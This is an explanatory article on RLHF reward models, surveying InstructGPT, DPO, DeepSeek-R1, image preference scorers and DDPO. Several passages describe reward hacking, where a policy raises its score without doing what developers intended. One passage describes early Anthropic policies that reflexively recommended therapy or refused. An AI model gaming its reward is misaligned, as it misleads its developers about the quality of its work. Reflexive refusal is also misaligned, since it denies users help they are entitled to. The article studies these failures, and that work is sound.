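# Whether RLHF can skip reward-model training

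## The three stages of RLHF and the ways to leave out the second

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training an AI model on people's judgements of its outputs. It suits tasks where a good result is easy to recognise but hard to define with a formula, such as writing a helpful answer or making an attractive picture. Most people can compare two candidates and pick the better one. RLHF turns many such choices into a numerical score, then adjusts the model so that its outputs score higher.

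Standard RLHF has three stages. In the first, supervised tuning, the model learns to imitate example outputs. In the second, the developer trains a separate reward model to predict which outputs people prefer. In the third, the tuned model produces new outputs, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely.

The second stage, reward-model training, requires a batch of human comparisons and a second large model, and the developer may have to repeat it as the first model changes. Some researchers therefore leave it out, most openly in work on image generators, where they optimise directly against a scorer someone else has built. How much they lose depends on what the reward model was doing.

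### How InstructGPT did it

The three-stage method became standard with InstructGPT, OpenAI's predecessor to ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) started from GPT-3, which had been trained only to continue text from the internet, and used judgements from about 40 hired contractors.

Supervised tuning used about 13,000 prompts, some from customers of OpenAI's API and some from the contractors, who also wrote demonstrations of good responses that GPT-3 learned to imitate. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy, a rule that gives a probability to every possible output for a given prompt. A copy of the policy, frozen after supervised tuning and before any reinforcement learning, serves as the reference model.

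Training the reward model took about 33,000 prompts. For each one, a contractor ranked four to nine responses from OpenAI's own models, giving 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons. The reward model began as a copy of the tuned GPT-3 without its last layer, which picks the next word, and was trained to produce a single number instead. It had 6 billion parameters even when the policy had 175 billion, because the smaller size saved a lot of computing and training at the larger size could be unstable.

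To get from rankings to scores, Ouyang and colleagues relied on the Bradley–Terry model, an assumption about how preferences relate to scores. If response A has the score r_A and response B the score r_B, the chance that a person prefers A is the logistic function σ of the difference:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and 1 / (1 + exp(−0.8)) is about 0.69, so the reward model in effect predicts that A wins 69 times in 100. Training compares that prediction with what the contractor chose. The loss for one pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the actual choice: about 0.37 if the contractor picked A, about 1.17 if the contractor picked B. Written out for a prompt x with K ranked responses, where y_w is the preferred response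 of a pair and y_l the rejected one, the loss is

loss = −(1 / number of pairs) × the sum over pairs of log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

and training averages this over all prompts. Each step moves the scores in whichever direction would have made the contractor's choice less surprising. A wrong prediction moves them further: in the example the push is proportional to 0.31 when A wins and to 0.69 when B does.

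The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same 0.69, so a reward has no natural zero, and Ouyang and colleagues had to set one by shifting the scores until the contractors' own demonstrations averaged 0. The formula also puts all responses on one scale, so no set of scores can accurately represent a circular preference (A over B, B over C, C over A). A group that splits 69 to 31 over a pair produces the same loss as one person who wavers in the same proportion.

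In a check with the contractors split into five groups, reward models predicted the choices of people in their training groups 72.4% of the time and those of people in the group left out 69.6% of the time. Two contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. The reward models therefore predicted a contractor's choice about as well as another contractor would have, but they were still wrong on more than a quarter of pairs.

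The last stage used about 31,000 prompts and no human labels. The contractors preferred the outputs of the finished 175-billion-parameter model, InstructGPT, over those of plain GPT-3 85% of the time. They preferred its outputs over those of the same-sized model with supervised tuning alone about 73% of the time, which is a fairer measure of what the second and third stages contributed.

Ouyang and colleagues note that the second and third stages can be repeated, with the developer collecting new comparisons on the current best policy, then using them to train a new reward model and then a new policy. In practice, most of their comparisons came from the supervised models, and only some came from policies that had already gone through reinforcement learning. In both cases, the reward model learned from outputs of the same family of models that it would later score.

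### What the third stage optimises

The reinforcement learning in RLHF is simpler than the textbook kind. A program draws a prompt, the policy writes one response, the reward model returns one score for the whole response, and the episode ends. In the usual problem, an agent takes many actions, and each one changes its situation. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that in RLHF the response does not determine the next prompt. The reward comes from a learned model of preferences, "or any other classification model" in Lambert's words, instead of from a game or a robot's surroundings.

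Maximising the score alone would be a mistake, because the reward model is an imperfect copy of human judgement and the policy can drift towards outputs on which the two disagree. The usual safeguard is a KL penalty, a term that charges the policy for moving away from the reference model. For a prompt x the objective is

maximise: average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

π is the policy, π_ref the reference model, y a response written by the policy, and β a number the developer chooses. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Here it is the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over the policy's own responses. Ouyang and colleagues included the penalty to limit over-optimisation, the stage of training at which the score still rises while true quality falls. They also mixed in some of GPT-3's original training text, because reinforcement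 learning had worsened the model's results on several public language benchmarks.

This objective has an exact solution. The best possible policy is

π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) over all possible responses, and serves only to make the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this is the optimum, solve the formula for r and substitute the result into the objective. Everything collapses to β log Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π_opt). The first term does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions coincide. So the maximum lies exactly at π = π_opt.

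The ideal outcome of RLHF is the reference model with its probabilities reweighted by exp(reward/β). Suppose the two responses from before, with scores of 1.2 and 0.4, are the only possible ones, and the reference model gives each a probability of 50%. With β = 1, the better response ends up at 69%. With β = 5, the penalty dominates and it reaches only 54%, while with β = 0.2 it reaches 98%. The result also depends on the reference model's probabilities. If the better response started at only 1%, it would end up at about 2% with β = 1 and about 36% with β = 0.2. A response that starts at zero stays there whatever its score.

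If the reward model overrates a response by one point, the weight of that response grows by a factor of exp(1/β), which is about 2.7 at β = 1 and about 148 at β = 0.2. The reward model's errors therefore have more effect on what the policy produces when the developer optimises harder by lowering β.

Nobody can compute π_opt directly for a language model, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible text. Reinforcement learning approximates it by repeatedly generating outputs, scoring them and adjusting the policy. Ouyang and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that restrains how far any one update can move the policy. Neither the objective nor its solution depends on where r came from. Mathematically, r can be any function that maps a prompt and an output to a number, so it is possible to leave out the second stage.

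### Image generators

Most current image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove a little of it at a time, typically over tens of steps, until a picture remains. A scorer has little to judge before the end, so it scores only the finished picture, much as a reward model scores a finished response.

A language model gives each word an explicit probability, and the product of these is the probability of the whole response, but the probability of a finished picture from a diffusion model is hard to compute. The first diffusion experiments avoided this problem by treating each denoising step as a separate decision. Otherwise the scheme is the same. The image generator is the policy, a frozen copy of it is the reference model, and something has to supply the reward r.

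### Four things that "skipping" can mean

Researchers who say that they do without reward-model training may mean any of four rather different things.

A developer can skip the second stage by reusing an existing preference predictor, which is any model that estimates which outputs people prefer, whatever its original purpose. The developer downloads the predictor, keeps its weights fixed and runs the third stage against it. This is the usual choice in work on diffusion models. The developer collects no comparisons and trains no second model because someone has already done both. Whoever trained the predictor also decided whose opinions to use, what instructions those people received and which models produced the outputs they judged. OpenAI's contractors ranked responses from models closely related to InstructGPT, but a borrowed predictor may not have been trained on any outputs from the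 policy it will score. Because its weights are fixed, it also cannot be repeatedly retrained on fresh comparisons. The advantage is that many projects can use one predictor instead of each collecting comparisons and training its own.

Another possibility is a judge model, a general-purpose language or vision-language model that the developer prompts to score or compare outputs. The developer can change the criteria by rewriting the prompt. For open-ended tasks, the prompt often contains a rubric, a list of explicit criteria. According to *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), the judge assesses each criterion separately and the training program combines the results into one number, which extends reinforcement learning to tasks without a right answer but makes it depend heavily on the quality of the judge. Human comparisons still have an indirect influence, because most general-purpose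 models have themselves gone through preference training, and the choices people made for that training shape what the judge rewards.

A developer can also keep the comparisons and drop the reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the closed-form optimum above to rewrite the reward in terms of the policy's own probabilities, then trains the policy on comparison pairs with a loss much like the Bradley–Terry one. *InstructionCP* (2024), a paper on adapting language models to new languages, lists two related methods. Identity policy optimisation (IPO) also learns from pairs but does not presuppose a reward model, while Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) needs only a label marking each output as desirable or undesirable. These methods remove the need for a separate reward model and its training run, but they still require preference judgements. In their basic form they are also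 offline, meaning that they learn from a dataset collected beforehand, whereas PPO is online and learns from new outputs of the current policy. Lambert considers such methods far simpler than reinforcement learning, but adds that the reinforcement learning methods "continue to win out".

The remaining option is to reward correctness instead of human preference, which a developer can do where a program can check whether an answer is correct. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of learning from rewards, calls rewards of this kind rule-based and notes that other authors call them verifiable, hence the common abbreviation RLVR, for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

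### Rules in place of preferences: DeepSeek-R1

The Chinese company DeepSeek made rule-based rewards famous with its reasoning model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) first describes an experimental version, R1-Zero, whose reward had two equally weighted parts. An accuracy reward checked the final answer to a mathematics problem against the known one, or ran a program against test cases. A format reward checked that the model had put its reasoning between the prescribed markers. R1-Zero also skipped supervised tuning, which left only the last of the three stages. For each question the policy wrote 16 answers, and the algorithm raised the probability of those that scored above the group's average and lowered that of the rest. Over 10,400 training steps, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

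DeepSeek gave two reasons for avoiding trained reward models on reasoning tasks. First, in its experience, they are prone to reward hacking during large-scale reinforcement learning, in which the policy finds a way to raise its score without doing what the developer wanted. Second, retraining them to keep up takes computing power and complicates the procedure. A fixed, borrowed predictor avoids the retraining, but it is still a neural network that a policy can learn to exploit.

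However, improvement under a rule-based reward does not always prove that the model learned anything from the rule. *Sailing by the Stars* cites work in which random and even incorrect rewards did as well as correct ones for some models, including Qwen2.5-Math. In some cases, the training may only have brought out abilities the model already had.

R1-Zero also shows the limits of rule-based rewards. It mixed languages within a single answer, its reasoning was hard to read, and it was weak at writing and open-ended questions, for which no program can check the answer. So for the released model, R1, DeepSeek went back to training reward models, one for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of responses and one for safety on 106,000 prompts with responses marked safe or unsafe. DeepSeek used its earlier model DeepSeek-V3, instead of human contractors, to compare the responses in the helpfulness pairs.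 The model judged each pair four times, with the order of the responses shuffled, and DeepSeek kept only the pairs with a clear winner.

In the final round of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek used the preference rewards only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer exposure could lead to reward hacking. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), another survey, also interprets the order of the stages to mean that the neural rewards became usable only after the rule-based stage and a further round of supervised tuning had made the model's reasoning reliable.

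### What the recipes look like in late 2026

The choice of reward now affects far more computing than it did when InstructGPT was trained. *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) reproduces an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that, between early 2024 and late 2026, the share of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined computing used for reinforcement learning and other training after the initial phase rose from 5% to 55%, while the initial phase's share fell from 67% to 7%. Neither company publishes its full training recipe, so what follows relies on detailed accounts from developers who release their models' weights.

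Their recipes mix several sources of reward. *GLM-5* (2026), the report on a Chinese open-weight model, combines rules, trained reward models that score outcomes, and generative reward models. A generative reward model is a language model that writes an assessment before giving a score, and developers often train one specifically for this purpose. *GLM-5* justifies the mixture by arguing that rules are precise but cover only what a rule can express, while generative models are harder to exploit but noisier.

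NVIDIA's reports give the fullest description of trained generative reward models. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the company used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3, an open model with 235 billion parameters, to judge pairs of responses, partly on public human comparisons. The report cites several studies in which generative reward models generalise better than traditional Bradley–Terry models and so lower the risk of reward hacking. A few months later, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reused the same preference data and largely the same recipe for a different policy.

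By October 2026, one NVIDIA recipe combined nearly every option. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a single stage that runs reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and RLHF together, sending each output either to a program that checks it or to a reward model. NVIDIA then trains specialist copies of the larger model, Super, and has a final version learn from all of them. The reasoning specialist gets its coding rewards from running the code, and its mathematics and science rewards from a ready-made judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which decides whether the answer is right. NVIDIA still trained its own reward model for the conversation specialist, which learns mainly by RLHF. It collected new preference data and trained a new variant of its generative reward model, which compares each response with a fixed one from Google's Gemma 4.

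"Verifiable" is now used loosely. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) includes chat and safety tasks in its verifiable-reward stage, along with mathematics and code.

DeepSeek has gone furthest toward removing the second stage. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) drops the conventional reward model, which outputs a single number. For tasks that are hard to verify, the policy itself scores the outputs against rubrics, and reinforcement learning jointly improves its judging and its answering. DeepSeek reports that this needs only minimal human annotation. This is still reward-model training in the sense that the scorer learns to score, but there is no longer a separate model to train. Unlike a fixed predictor, the scorer changes with every update of the policy.

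*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) tested whether training a judge is worthwhile, using a judge and a policy of 4 billion parameters each and rating the resulting policies on an Elo scale like the one used in chess. When the judge gave its verdict without written reasoning, the policy peaked at 961 with a trained judge and at 476 with the same model without that training. When the judge reasoned first, the trained judge again produced the higher peak, 803, but the policy then got worse. By step 460 it had fallen to 501, below the 542 of the policy that learned from the untrained judge.

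## The case for training a reward model for the task

Two years before InstructGPT, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether a reward model was worth training for a narrower task, summarising Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Researchers usually scored summaries with ROUGE, a formula that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with one written by a person. ROUGE is free, needs no preference data and never changes. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), the team paid people to compare summaries, trained a reward model on their choices, and checked whether optimising that model or ROUGE produced better summaries.

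### A learned reward against a fixed metric

"Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback" trained a reward model on 64,832 comparisons, using the Bradley–Terry loss. For each comparison, a labeller chose the better of two summaries of the same post. Reinforcement learning with this reward model then produced policies of 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters. People preferred the smaller policy's summaries to the ones written by the posts' authors 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times its size trained only with supervised fine-tuning. Some of the gain came from the policies writing longer summaries, but after a correction for length, people still preferred the larger policy's summaries about 65% of the time.

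To compare ROUGE with reward models, Stiennon and colleagues used best-of-N sampling, which is simpler than reinforcement learning. The supervised model writes N summaries of a post, a scorer rates them, and the top-rated one is kept. A larger N means stronger optimisation for the scorer's ratings. Labellers then judged the selected summaries. As N grew, selection by ROUGE stopped helping sooner than selection by any of the reward models, and its best result was much lower. ROUGE also became less accurate as the summaries improved. It agreed with labellers about 57% of the time on pairs from supervised models, but only about 50% of the time, no better than chance, on pairs from the policy trained on human feedback. The reward models still agreed with labellers on 62% of those pairs.

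ROUGE is a weak baseline, though, because it counts overlapping words, while the predictors that developers borrow today were trained on human choices. The experiment is good evidence for learning from preferences, but not for the stronger claim that each project must train its own reward model. Another result from the study is evidence against that claim. The 6.7-billion-parameter reward model, trained only on Reddit posts, agreed with labellers on 66.5% of pairs of news summaries, about as often as labellers agreed with each other (66.9%).

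The reward model was biased towards longer summaries. When labellers made small edits to improve a summary, the model preferred the edited version 82.8% of the time, close to the 84.1% for a separate group of people. When the edits also made the summary shorter, the model preferred the edited version only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for people. Anyone can run this check on a predictor someone else trained, but a developer who trains the reward model can also collect comparisons that correct the bias.

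### Refreshing the reward model as the policy improves

Nearly a quarter of the comparisons behind Stiennon and colleagues' final reward model included a summary from a policy already trained with reinforcement learning, according to the counts in their appendix. Anthropic made this a regular practice. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) found that their reward model became less reliable at high scores, which they attributed to a shortage of high-scoring examples. A policy trained to score highly produces such examples, so roughly every week for about five weeks, they had crowdworkers choose between pairs of replies from the latest policies, added these comparisons to the old ones, and trained a new reward model and a new policy. Because reinforcement learning makes a policy's outputs less varied,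 they kept several versions of the policy in use at once.

The resulting helpfulness data consisted of 44,000 comparisons of replies from the initial model, 52,000 from best-of-N sampling (usually with N = 16), and 22,000 from the weekly policies. The final reward model predicted the crowdworkers' choice in 74%, 70% and 67% of these comparisons, respectively. Better replies are harder to tell apart, even for a reward model trained on similar ones.

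To test whether the fresh data helped, Bai and colleagues trained two 52-billion-parameter policies with identical settings. The first policy's reward model was trained on the 44,000 comparisons from the initial model, and the second's on the same number drawn evenly from all three sources. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy, and the improvement cannot have come from a larger dataset. It may not all have come from the weekly refresh either, since a third of the mixture was best-of-N output. Bai and colleagues also suspected that their crowdworkers had improved over the project, which would also make the later comparisons more valuable. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey, likewise calls repeated retraining effective but expensive and slow.

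Control over the data also helped Bai and colleagues find the cause of a fault. Some early policies recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. When collecting the harmlessness data, crowdworkers had tried to provoke the model and had picked the more harmful of two replies to see how far it would go. As a result, the data contained hardly any thoughtful answers to harmful requests, and a flat refusal already scored near the top. Bai and colleagues partly solved the problem by using more helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning, and planned to have crowdworkers choose the best reply in future. A developer using someone else's reward model would see the same fault but might never learn how the labellers had made their choices.

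Their results also contain a counterexample, which shows that a mismatch between the reward model's data and the policy does harm but doesn't always prevent improvement. Nearly all the preference data came from models with 52 billion parameters, so it didn't resemble the outputs of much smaller policies. Training these small policies was less stable, but even some that were more than fifty times smaller improved.

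### How image reward models are made

Developers of image generators can borrow a predictor because a few groups have trained their own and published them. In *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) closely followed the method used for language models. They selected 10,000 varied prompts, with four to nine images for each, from DiffusionDB, a public collection of real users' prompts and the resulting images. Hired annotators first categorised each prompt and flagged any problems. They then rated each image on its match with the prompt, its fidelity and its harmlessness, and finally ranked the images. Inspectors double-checked every annotation. After two months the team had valid rankings for 8,878 prompts, which gave 136,892 pairs of images.

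The reward model, ImageReward, started from BLIP, a model trained on captioned images, with a small added network that outputs one number. It overfitted quickly, so Xu and colleagues froze part of BLIP during training. On 6,399 held-out pairs, ImageReward chose the image that people had preferred 65.1% of the time, compared with 57.8% for BLIP without preference training. ImageReward's rate was close to the 65.3% at which two annotators agreed with each other. Its accuracy varies with the prompt. *DPOK* (2023), a paper on reinforcement learning for image generators, reports that on simpler prompts ImageReward agreed with people 86% of the time when the prompt specified a colour and 74% when it specified a number of objects.

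For *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) built a free web app to collect comparisons from people who wanted the pictures. A user types a prompt, sees two images, and picks one or declares a tie. A new image then replaces the loser. The app supplied 583,747 training examples from 4,375 users. The scorer, PickScore, is a version of CLIP, a model that turns a text and an image into two lists of numbers and measures how well they match. They trained it with a loss like InstructGPT's, except that a tie counts as a 50–50 preference.

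On 500 held-out examples, PickScore reached 70.5%, while random guessing got 56.8% because ties earn partial credit. Friends and colleagues of the researchers scored 68.0%, though they were at a disadvantage because they did not know what the user had in mind when writing the prompt. ImageReward, which was trained on judgements from hired annotators, reached 61.1%. PickScore's lead over ImageReward supports asking a task's actual users, and few reward models borrowed from elsewhere were trained on data from the developer's own users.

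The Human Preference Score (HPS) series grew by covering more generators. Its first dataset held 25,000 choices by Discord users, all between Stable Diffusion images. *Human Preference Score v2* (2023) describes a successor with 798,000 pairwise choices over images from nine models and some real photographs. For *HPSv3* (2025), the developers ran the old prompts through newer generators and added choices by Midjourney users. They also included 57,759 high-quality photographs so that the scorer would learn what the highest-quality images look like. HPSv3 is built on a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, whereas HPSv2 used CLIP.

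*Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested these scorers on four sets of human comparisons. HPDv2 and HPDv3 are the datasets made for HPSv2 and HPSv3, and GenAI-Bench comes from a separate platform for evaluating generators. The figures are the percentage of pairs on which the scorer agreed with people.

| Scorer | ImageReward test set | HPDv2 | HPDv3 | GenAI-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
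| ImageReward | 65.2 | 74.0 | 58.7 | 63.4 |
| PickScore | 62.7 | 79.4 | 65.7 | 70.0 |
| HPSv2 | 65.6 | 82.6 | 64.7 | 67.6 |
| HPSv3 | 67.0 | 85.4 | 76.0 | 71.0 |

HPSv3 leads the 2023 scorers by at least ten points on HPDv3, which includes images from newer generators. But HPSv3 has an advantage there because it trained on data from the same collection, so its lead is weak evidence that the older scorers are outdated. On GenAI-Bench, which none of the four scorers trained on, PickScore is within a point of HPSv3.

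### HPSv3++ and the ageing of a frozen scorer

*HPSv3++* (June 2026) argues most directly that a frozen scorer goes out of date, because new generators make images unlike those the scorer was trained on, and reinforcement learning then moves each generator's images further from that training data. As training proceeds, the images for any one prompt also become more alike, so the scorer has to judge finer differences. In one run, the standard deviation of HPSv3's scores within a group of images fell from 1.07 to 0.82. The reinforcement learning algorithm learns from these differences in score.

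To collect new human labels, the developers wrote or gathered about 185,000 prompts and generated six images for each with Qwen-Image, a strong generator absent from HPSv3's training data. Annotators picked the best and worst of the six, once for faithfulness to the prompt and once for visual quality. All six came from the same generator because a scorer also compares images from a single generator during reinforcement learning. The developers then discarded a label if both HPSv3 and a general vision-language model disagreed with it. Together with other cleaning, this cut about 309,000 pairs to 212,000. The test pairs went through the same filter, so accuracy on them is probably slightly inflated.

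Training had two parts. In the first, a version of HPSv3 on a newer 8-billion-parameter backbone learned from the new pairs. To keep it from forgetting the old ones, the developers computed two gradients at each step, g_new on the new data and g_old on the old. If the two conflicted, meaning that their inner product was negative, they used

g = g_new − (g_new · g_old / ‖g_old‖²) × g_old

which removes the part of the update that would undo the earlier learning. In the second part, the reward model received two extra inputs, an estimate of the generator's capability, inferred from the images, and a number for how far reinforcement learning had progressed. This part added about 54,000 unlabelled groups of images from different generators and different moments in training, with a loss that encouraged the model to spread out its scores within a group.

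Accuracy rose from 76.9% to 86.7% on HPDv3 and from 70.8% to 76.3% on GenAI-Bench. The fresh human labels explain less of this gain than one might expect. After the first part of training alone, accuracy on HPDv3 was 76.5%, slightly below the original HPSv3. On the new Qwen-Image test pairs, the first part raised accuracy from 73.3% to 79.8% for faithfulness, but only from 74.5% to 74.7% for visual quality. The large gain on HPDv3 came with the second part, which also trains the model to rank images across generators. Some of that gain may come from recognising the stronger generator if many HPDv3 pairs compare images from different generators, as is common in such datasets.

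The spread of scores is not very convincing evidence either. With HPSv3++, it grew from 1.23 to 2.67 during reinforcement learning, but the training loss encouraged a larger spread. Raising the progress number also widens the spread, even when the images stay the same.

The downstream results are better evidence. The developers trained three generators for 500 steps against each scorer, with everything else equal. For Qwen-Image, 12 annotators compared the results on 100 prompts and preferred the policy trained with HPSv3++ 77.5% of the time. On GenEval, an automatic test of whether a picture contains the right objects in the right number, colours and positions, FLUX.1-dev rose from 0.870 to 0.903 with HPSv3++ but fell to 0.825 with HPSv3. The older generator SDXL got worse with both, falling from 0.869 to 0.831 with HPSv3++ and 0.803 with HPSv3. On Qwen-Image, HPSv3++ led at step 300 (0.976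 against 0.964), but the lead had disappeared by step 500. The developers add that the visual differences between the two scorers become less obvious with gentler training settings, so an up-to-date reward model seems to matter most to someone who plans to optimise hard.

This evidence favours a recent scorer over an old one, but it does not necessarily favour a separate reward model for every project. HPSv3++ kept its weights fixed during reinforcement learning. Its developers collected new labels only for Qwen-Image pictures, yet the scorer also helped FLUX.1-dev, which the older HPSv3 data already covered.

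### Building the reward model from the generator

InstructGPT's reward model began as a copy of a language model from the policy's own family. Image scorers usually start from a different kind of model than the image generator, such as a vision-language model. Most diffusion models work on a compressed version of the picture, called a latent, but a vision-language model needs the full pixels, so the program has to decode every picture before scoring it. Liu and colleagues avoid this step with their reward model DiNa-LRM, which is built on the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and scores the latent directly.

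The generator had learned from noisy latents, so Liu and colleagues add noise to both pictures of a pair during training and lower the confidence they expect from the reward model. They replace the logistic function of the Bradley–Terry model with Φ, the cumulative normal distribution:

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((r_A − r_B) / √(2 × (2σ² + 0.01)))

Here σ is the noise level, from 0 for a clean picture to 1 for pure noise. If the scores differ by 0.1, the predicted chance that A wins is 76% without noise but only 55% at σ = 0.4. The model therefore does not have to make confident predictions when noise makes the pictures hard to see.

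DiNa-LRM was trained on about 800,000 HPDv3 comparisons and averages 71.5% over the four test sets in the table, or 72.5% when it combines three noise levels. HPSv3 averages 74.8%, but DiNa-LRM cut peak memory by 51% and scoring computation by 71% in a method that passes the scorer's gradients straight back into the generator. DiNa-LRM is tied to one family of latents, so a developer with a different generator may well have to train another reward model. Long training runs against it also produced stray objects and drifting styles.

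### Training on the reward model's own errors

A developer who can retrain the reward model can also search for its mistakes. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) presents REFORM, a method for language models that uses the reward model itself to guide the search. A policy that already follows the preferences writes a response one token at a time. At each step, the program considers only tokens that are likely under this policy and favors the one that the reward model scores lowest. This is meant to produce a good response with a low score. To find bad responses with high scores, the program uses a policy trained on reversed preferences and steers it towards high scores.

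Pathmanathan and Huang do this for the 5% of training pairs that the reward model already ranks correctly with the most confidence, since earlier work suggested that such pairs influence it most. They keep only the responses that do reverse the ranking, add them to the data in the correct order, and retrain the reward model from scratch. This enlarged two safety datasets by a tenth, to 46,790 and 81,297 pairs. A rival method needed about eight times the original data.

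The retrained model was on average less easily misled by padding, repetition and misspelling, though slightly more easily misled by capital letters. Its accuracy on ordinary pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other (three and nine examples out of 512). No person labels the new pairs, so the method relies on the good policy still writing good responses while the program pushes it towards low scores. Pathmanathan and Huang checked this with two commercial language models and suggest human labels as an improvement, but they do not expect to find every failure. Even so, anyone who keeps a predictor's weights fixed cannot make this kind of repair.

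### What the stage costs

Computing is the smaller part of the cost of training a reward model. Kirstain and colleagues trained PickScore in under an hour on eight GPUs, and the first part of HPSv3++'s training took about two hours on eight newer ones. Stiennon and colleagues needed about 320 GPU-days for their larger policy, but that was for reinforcement learning, which a developer using someone else's predictor also has to pay for.

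Human judgement is the expensive part. Stiennon and colleagues report thousands of labeller hours, plus much of their own time spent writing instructions, answering questions and checking work. Every thousand hours works out to just under a minute per comparison, so labellers probably spent several minutes on each. They had to write down what they understood from each summary before they saw the post. Each update to the reward model requires paying for more labels.

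The labels are also noisy. Stiennon and colleagues' labellers agreed with each other on 72% of pairs. Bai and colleagues checked their crowdworkers' writing instead of their choices, and the crowdworkers agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time. A majority vote of three labellers raised agreement with OpenAI's researchers from 72% to 77% but tripled the work, and Stiennon and colleagues mostly chose to spend the money on labelling more pairs once each.

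A reward model's accuracy improves slowly as comparisons are added. In the summarisation study, doubling the number of comparisons added about 1.1 percentage points to accuracy, less than the 1.8 points from doubling the model's size. For ImageReward, increasing the number of prompts from 1,000 to 8,000 raised accuracy from 63.1% to 65.1%. A developer who needs only a rough reward model for a new task could therefore start with far fewer labels than these projects collected.

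## The case for a ready-made predictor: the first diffusion experiments

A developer who borrows an existing predictor benefits from all the labels it was trained on without having to collect them. In 2023, two groups did this with Stable Diffusion, a free image generator, and each first had to work out how to run reinforcement learning on a diffusion model. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) introduced denoising diffusion policy optimisation (DDPO) in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*. The other method, *DPOK*, came out of Google Research at about the same time. Neither group collected preferences to train on or trained a reward model. They were mainly interested in the algorithm and did not set out to test whether reward-model training is necessary, but they did show what happens without it.

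### Denoising as a series of decisions

Black and colleagues had Stable Diffusion make each picture in 50 steps, from pure noise, x_T, through x_{T−1}, x_{T−2} and so on to the finished picture x_0. At each step the network computes a mean μ_θ from the prompt c, the step number t and the current picture x_t, where θ stands for the network's weights. The sampler then draws the next picture from a normal distribution around that mean, with a fixed spread σ_t:

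p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t, c) = N(μ_θ(x_t, c, t), σ_t² I)

DDPO describes this procedure as a Markov decision process, the standard formal model of an agent that acts repeatedly. Its parts are:

- **State:** the prompt, the step number and the current noisy picture.
- **Action:** the next, slightly cleaner picture.
- **Policy:** the normal distribution above, which gives a probability to every possible next picture.
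- **Reward:** r(x_0, c), the score of the finished picture, after the last step, and zero after every other step.

The total reward for a series of steps is the score of the final picture, so a policy that maximises one also maximises the other.

Splitting the process up avoids having to compute the probability of a finished picture, which would mean adding up every series of noisy pictures that could have led to it. The probability of a single step comes from a bell curve whose centre and width the program already knows:

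log p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t, c) = −‖x_{t−1} − μ_θ(x_t, c, t)‖² / (2σ_t²) + constant

This is exact, and so is its gradient with respect to the weights.

### From a score to an update

The simpler version of DDPO uses the score-function estimator, also known as REINFORCE. ("Score" is the statistical name for the gradient of a log-probability here, and has nothing to do with the reward.) It estimates the gradient of the expected reward as

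average over generated pictures of: r(x_0, c) × the sum over steps of ∇_θ log p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t, c)

The program generates a picture, records every random step, and gives the result a score r. If the score is good, it moves each mean μ_θ towards the picture x_{t−1} sampled at that step. If the score is bad, it moves the mean away. The gradient with respect to the mean is r × (x_{t−1} − μ_θ) / σ_t². All 50 steps share the same r, even though some surely mattered more than others, so the method needs many pictures to average out the effects of chance.

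This calculation needs only the number r from the scorer. The developer doesn't need the scorer's gradients or weights, or to know how it works. This is a large part of why borrowing a scorer is practical, since the same training program can use a neural network, a file-size counter or a scorer on someone else's server.

The score-function estimate holds only for pictures generated with the current weights, so each batch allows a single update. The second version of DDPO gets more out of a batch through importance sampling, which multiplies each step's term by the ratio

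p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t, c) / p_θ_old(x_{t−1} | x_t, c)

where θ_old are the weights that generated the pictures. The ratio corrects for the fact that the updated policy would have taken those steps with a different probability. Black and colleagues generated 256 pictures per round and made four updates from them, each on 64 pictures.

The correction becomes unreliable when the new weights are far from the old ones, so Black and colleagues used clipping, a technique from PPO, the algorithm behind InstructGPT. A step stops contributing to the update once its ratio has moved a set distance from 1 in the direction the reward favours. They set this distance to 0.0001, which they describe as very small by the standards of reinforcement learning.

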